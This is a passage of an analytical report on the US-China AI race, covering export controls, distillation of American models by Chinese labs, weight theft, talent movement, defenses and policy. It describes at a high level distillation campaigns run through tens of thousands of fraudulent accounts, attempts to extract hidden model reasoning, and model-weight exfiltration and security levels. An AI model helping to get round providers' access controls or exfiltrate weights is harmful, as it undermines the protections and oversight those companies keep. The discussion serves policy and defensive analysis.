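**Release intervals.** DeepSeek had the clearest delay. It took 15 months to follow R1 with V4, and in between it failed to train R2 on Huawei's chips, which it would have had little reason to try without export controls. Other Chinese labs did not slow down in the same way. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, K2.6 and K3 at intervals of less than three months in 2026, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 ten weeks after GLM-5.1. Short intervals can hide a compute shortage if each new model is only slightly better, but Kimi K3 was a large improvement.

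The best evidence for critics of the export controls is that the US lead has shrunk since the controls began in 2022. Some experts put the lead at three years or more then, and it is now six to seven months. The critics ask why the gap hasn't grown if compute is decisive and the controls restrict it. Chan, who supports some controls, thinks they slowed China in the near term but also pushed its labs toward efficiency and domestic chips. According to Epoch AI, Z.ai says it trained its GLM-Image model entirely on Chinese chips, though an image generator is a much easier test than a frontier language model.

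Supporters reply that the controls had many loopholes for most of this period. RAND estimates that TSMC, deceived by a front company, made about three million chip dies for Huawei, which together had as much computing power as a million H100s. Chinese companies also bought H800s and H20s legally. Supporters argue that the gap shrank because China still got the chips, and that it would have shrunk further if the United States had sold them freely. They can also point out that the earliest estimates of the gap were guesses, made before researchers had a common scale for comparing models.

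Tang Jie, chief scientist of Z.ai, warned in January 2026 that the gap might actually be widening, because American companies keep many of their models private. Public tests don't yet confirm this, since the measured lag has stayed near its 2023–2025 average of seven months. Export controls have plausibly delayed Chinese labs by a few months, but the record doesn't support Anthropic's claim that they have been "incredibly successful" at slowing Chinese models.

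If compute is decisive, Chinese models should fall further behind in 2027 as American companies install new chips and the rental rule takes effect. If the lag instead stays at six to seven months while the compute gap doubles, the critics will have a much stronger case.

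## Distillation, stolen weights and other leaks of know-how

Chinese labs build better models than you would expect from their computing power alone, partly because they learn from American companies. They can train on answers from American models, copy published ideas and hire people who know unpublished ones. A government could also steal a finished model. Chip controls don't directly stop any of this.

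### What distillation transfers

In its original form, distillation trains a student model to reproduce the probability that a teacher model gives to every possible next word. If the teacher gives word w the probability p(w) and the student gives it q(w), training reduces

loss = −Σ p(w) × log q(w)

Companies that sell access to a model usually show customers only the text it produces. A rival can then train its own model only on that text, which teaches it less per word. If the teacher model gives "lake" a 60% chance of being the next word and "river" 35%, the original method of distillation uses both probabilities, but the text shows only "lake". In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published on Interconnects, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, therefore describes today's distillation as training on synthetic data.

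Answers copied from another company's model are most useful after pretraining, when a developer fine-tunes its own model on good examples. Pretraining takes trillions of tokens (pieces of words), more than a rival could easily collect this way, but fine-tuning takes far fewer. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert puts a typical fine-tuning set at about a million prompts, and Olmo 3's set had 20 billion tokens. He thinks copied answers help most when a lab enters a field where it is weak, because they give its model a first set of good examples.

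Reinforcement learning follows, and distillation can't replace it, because the model has to learn from its own attempts. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) adds that pure imitation works badly on long tasks. A simple model shows why. If a student makes an unrecoverable mistake with probability ε at each step, then

chance of finishing n steps = (1 − ε)ⁿ

If the student has a 1% chance of such a mistake at each step, it finishes 90% of ten-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks. This fits the finding that Chinese models fall further behind on long tasks, though a shortage of compute for reinforcement learning would have the same effect.

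Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that the later stages of training grew from about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to a projected 55% in late 2026. Distillation therefore helps with the part of training that has grown most. But Lambert expects distillation to matter less over time, because reinforcement learning accounts for a growing share of a model's final performance.

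### How many months distillation is worth

*The Distillation Game* tests how much a small model learns from different kinds of answers. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), the student was a Llama model with 3 billion weights, and the teachers were commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The table gives the student's accuracy on school word problems (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH):

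| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Gemini's reasoning | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Claude's reasoning | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT's reasoning | 54.8% | 14.8% |

Written reasoning helped the student model a great deal on easy problems, but on hard ones it added only one to five percentage points over training on final answers. The student was also very small and started near zero, so the test doesn't measure how much a lab like Moonshot gains when its model is already strong.

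Distillation between larger models gives better evidence. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, the student scored 94% on MATH, compared with R1's 97%. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, it scored 62% to R1's 72%. A student with 1.5 billion weights still scored 84% on MATH but only 34% on GPQA, so a narrow skill transfers more easily than broad knowledge.

Epoch AI guesses, based partly on cases like these, that distillation narrows the compute gap several-fold. It also drew on Olmo 3, which beat comparable open models with a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so Epoch treats that saving as an upper bound on what distillation itself saves.

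A saving in compute can be converted into months. Epoch's index rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of e, and the frontier rises by 14 points a year. If distillation saves a factor k, then

months gained = 12 × 6.5 × ln k / 14

A factor of two is worth about four months, a factor of three six months and a factor of five nine months.

In July, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, put the US lead at six to nine months and said it could have been "a year to 18 months" without distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). By this high estimate, distillation would have erased six to nine months of the lead, which requires a factor of three to five. Chinese labs seem to make up a factor of only two to five by all means together, so if Chhabra is right, little of it could come from their own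 inventions or from ideas they learned in other ways.

ChinaTalk's estimates imply a smaller effect, with Chinese labs gaining about seven months from all the ways they follow American work. Distillation is only one of those ways, so three to five months is a more plausible range for its effect, though nobody has measured it. Lambert is more skeptical and doubts that anyone could easily measure the effect as a time gap.

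### What the accusers have shown

Anthropic made the first detailed accusation on February 23, 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It said three Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic based these attributions on network addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other companies.

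The details about MiniMax are the most persuasive. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and compared the campaign's timing with MiniMax's public plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved almost half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Lambert used the number of exchanges to estimate how much data the labs collected. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax would have obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to noticeably improve a model's later training. He considers DeepSeek's share negligible, but the same assumption gives DeepSeek 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, and Epoch notes that about 4 billion are enough to distill R1. Lambert may still be right that the exchanges had little effect on DeepSeek's main models, since DeepSeek used some of them for grading and for rewriting politically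 sensitive answers.

OpenAI also accused DeepSeek, telling a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. On September 30, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described another campaign, which tried to obtain the model reasoning that OpenAI hides from customers. More than 4,000 users sent 16,000 such requests in July, and OpenAI linked the core of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. There were about a thousandth as many requests as the exchanges Anthropic counted, and OpenAI said the attempts had not necessarily succeeded. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for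 the link to Moonshot.

On September 8, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued the US government's fullest statement on distillation, a joint advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development.

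Some of the advisory's details can't be right as written. The agencies say DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, which could explain some of the other models on the list, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period they give. The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI published that model's weights for anyone to use.

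The agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came too late to matter. Anthropic published Fable 5's system card on June 9, and Moonshot announced K3 37 days later, on July 16. Moonshot could have added some data near the end of training, but it had little time for the reinforcement learning that usually follows.

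Moonshot denied in July that distillation had produced K3, and VOA reports that it credited changes to the model's architecture. Beijing called the American claims "unfounded accusations" and said many AI companies use distillation, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that independent researchers also pointed to the lack of evidence about K3.

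Outsiders can test a model for signs that it was trained on another model's output. Moonshot's K3 sometimes introduces itself as Claude, which suggests that its training data contained Claude's answers. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* found that K3 doesn't change its style when told to act as Claude, so any Claude material probably became part of its default style. Neither result shows how much Claude data Moonshot used or where it came from. Some could have come from the public internet, which contains many of Claude's answers.

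The companies' account records would be better evidence, but they are private. An independent auditor could inspect them without publishing customers' data. For now, it is credible that Chinese labs collected answers on a large scale, because several companies and agencies report it in detail. The claim that this explains most of the labs' progress is much weaker, and Anthropic and OpenAI both gain commercially if the public believes it.

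### Stolen weights

Stealing a model's weights can erase a lead of any length. A Chinese lab with the weights of a two-month-old American model would be two months behind, whether the lead had been six months or 24. The gap could then grow again as American companies released new models, but if China could steal the newest one every four months, its lag would never exceed four months.

Anyone who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it and doesn't automatically learn how the developer trained it. But they can retrain the model, remove its safeguards and read its hidden reasoning. They also get the full probabilities for every word, so they can use the original form of distillation. A successful theft would therefore bypass every defense against copying the model's answers.

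RAND's 2024 study of model security, which Parrack cites, defines five levels by the attackers that each should stop:

| Security level | Attackers a company should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

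China would presumably make stealing a frontier model a top priority, so only level 5 security would make the US lead dependable. RAND judged in 2024 that companies would need years to reach that level. Even two years would be as long as the longest lead Anthropic hopes for.

Anthropic's security standard has been more modest. When it strengthened its protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. Its security may have improved since then, but reaching level 5 would require much more than a routine upgrade.

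One of its measures was a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. A model with 3 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up three terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Sending it out would take less than seven hours at one gigabit a second but four weeks at ten megabits a second, which would give security staff a better chance to notice. The limit doesn't help against an employee who can copy the weights onto a drive, so companies also need strict control over who can reach them.

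There is little evidence about theft. Victims may not notice it and have little reason to announce it, so the absence of public cases is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

### Ideas and people

A new training method may fit on a few pages, and its inventor can explain it in a short conversation. If training compute grows fivefold and methods improve threefold each year, every month that American labs keep their methods secret adds about 0.4 months to the lead, so a full year of secrecy would add almost five months.

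Such secrecy would be hard to achieve. Researchers talk to friends at other labs and change jobs, and competitors can often tell from a new product that an idea works, even when its developer publishes nothing. Some employees also take documents. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI hardware while secretly working with Chinese companies.

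Most movement of talent still favors the United States. By 2025, only 13 of the 100 Chinese-origin researchers whom Qian discusses had left US institutions, and not necessarily for China. People of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025, so excluding them to prevent leaks would deprive American labs of over a third of their best researchers.

Pay probably helps keep them there, although the gap may be smaller than the eightfold difference Qian reports. Epoch estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for living costs, it finds that the American companies pay about twice as much. Qian's and Epoch's estimates may cover different jobs, since American labs have paid exceptional sums to a few senior researchers. Even a few departures can matter, because one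 person who knows which experiments failed could save a Chinese lab months of work.

Open-weight models spread knowledge in both directions between the US and China. The American company Thinking Machines used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to the investment firm Sequoia Capital. It could do so legally because Moonshot had published the weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid rivals to use their models' answers this way. If Chinese labs stopped publishing, American developers would lose a source of ideas and training data too.

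### How companies can limit copying

American companies mainly defend themselves by hiding their models' reasoning, checking customers' identities and closing suspicious accounts. Chhabra said in July that Anthropic was closing "millions of accounts per week" that helped with distillation, but the campaigns continued. Anthropic reported in September that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days.

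Blocking most distillation may not be enough, because a lab doesn't need all the data it can get. Epoch thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. If Anthropic had blocked 95% of that traffic, MiniMax would still have had 5 billion, more than the 4 billion needed to distill R1. Losing the rest would have narrowed the range of skills it could copy, but probably not in proportion. By contrast, blocking 95% of rented chips would remove almost all the computing power they provide.

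Companies can also make their models' answers less useful for training other models. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) tests a method that lets a model reason normally, then degrades the written reasoning. Two student models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, learned less when trained on the altered text. Telling the original model to write reasoning that was bad for training did not work, and the students' accuracy stayed within 3% of their accuracy with normal text.

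The three agencies recommend altering answers for suspected copiers. They also suggest sending those customers to weaker models without telling them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Keeping this secret avoids prompting a rival to open new accounts, but a wrongly suspected customer gets worse answers and doesn't know why.

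Penalties would help only if the United States could reliably catch and punish offenders. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) concludes from an economic model that some finite penalty always deters distillation when companies can detect it reliably. In the simplest case, a lab that gains G and has a chance q of being punished will stop if

penalty > G / q

When q is 90%, the penalty only has to be slightly larger than the gain, but when q is 5%, it has to be 20 times the gain. A Chinese company without assets in the United States could ignore an American fine, so q may be low even when the evidence is good. Restrictions on its access to chips or foreign customers would be harder to ignore.

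A company can stop outsiders from distilling a model by not selling access to it. Epoch notes that leading labs could keep their strongest models to themselves or offer them only to selected customers. Lambert doubts that any leading lab will stop selling general access, because those sales are too important to the business. Delaying general access by a few months is more realistic and would also give the company time for safety tests.

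Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that an end to distillation would be only a temporary setback, and that independent labs would suffer most because large companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance could use their own data. Lambert adds that the best teacher is often not the strongest model, so Chinese labs could use open-weight models instead. Better defenses might therefore recover only part of the three to five months, and only temporarily.

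### What Washington has tried

The AI Diffusion Rule, now withdrawn, was the first to put model weights under export control. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that the laws behind the rule still allow such controls.

The Commerce Department used that power in June 2026, when it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license to export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. The requirement went much further than keeping the models from China. Taken literally, it could apply to a British safety tester or a Canadian engineer in Anthropic's own office.

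A license requirement can stop lawful sales quickly, but it does little against fraudulent accounts or theft, since the people involved are already hiding who they are. An order issued after a model's release could also easily come too late. If the agencies are right that Moonshot used Fable 5's answers for K3, it collected them within about five weeks of Fable 5's release.

In an April 2026 memo, the White House acknowledged that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Daily AI Bites (2026), though they may perform comparably on some benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. This assessment is more cautious than the one the agencies gave in September.

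H.R. 8283, a bill in Congress, would direct the government to identify, punish and deter unauthorized distillation. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously on April 22, 2026, according to CNAS (2026). A committee vote is only an early step, and even popular bills may not become law. The Remote Access Security Act passed the full House by 369 votes to 22 in January but has not been enacted.

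In May, Anthropic asked Congress to state clearly that distillation attacks are illegal and to make it easier for companies to share evidence with each other and the government. Easier sharing would probably help more, because one company may see only a small part of a campaign that uses several models. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) urges policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes to the threat before committing to new restrictions.

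### Why know-how is harder to control than chips

The difference is partly one of size:

| What a lab obtains | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| A training method | A few pages |
| 4 billion tokens of answers | 16 gigabytes |
| 400 billion tokens of answers | 1.6 terabytes |
| The weights of a 3-trillion-weight model | 3 terabytes |
| 100,000 advanced chips | 12,500 servers |

Everything in the table except the servers can cross a border over the internet. Copying something leaves the original in place, so the owner may not know it was copied. Lambert thinks it is far easier to get banned access to a model than to smuggle tens of thousands of chips and set them up. He also thinks it is almost impossible to stop distillation completely.

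Anthropic argues that chip controls also limit distillation, because copying on a large scale requires advanced chips. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* repeats the point. The training step itself needs surprisingly few. A common approximation is

calculations = 6 × weights used for each token × tokens

R1 uses 37 billion weights for each token. Training a model of that size on 4 billion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁰ calculations, or 0.02% of what Epoch estimates R1 needed in total. Even 400 billion tokens would take about 2%. Chip controls therefore limit the large base model a lab starts with and the reinforcement learning it does after distillation, but they hardly limit the distillation itself.

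Chips are a better target than know-how for a government that wants a long lead, because chip controls can keep working even when ideas leak. Controls on know-how can add a few months if labs protect their weights.

### The cost to openness and safety research

Safety researchers often behave like the customers whom companies want to block. Anthropic looks for many similar prompts about one narrow ability, and a researcher testing whether a model deceives people might send such prompts. If the company secretly altered the model's answers, the researcher could publish wrong results about its safety. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on accounts for education and security research, because people trying to copy its models often used them to get access.

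Outside researchers can sometimes spot a model's bad intentions or mistakes in its written reasoning. When a company shows them only a summary, they have to trust the company's account of what the full text contained. *The Distillation Game* found that student models still learn something from summaries, so hiding the full reasoning hinders research without completely preventing distillation.

Secrecy about training methods could also slow the spread of safety methods. A company can publish a way to detect deception while keeping its compute-saving tricks private, but some research on how models work helps with both safety and efficiency. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The evidence on K3 is mixed. The tests of its persona found that its ordinary behavior matched Claude's on their safety questions, but those questions cover only a small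 part of what a safe model has to handle.

The Center for Data Innovation wants rules narrow enough not to harm the wider AI industry. For safety research, companies could give vetted outsiders unaltered answers and full reasoning under a confidentiality agreement. Independent evaluators already work inside some labs, but a university group studying several companies' models would need the same access from each.
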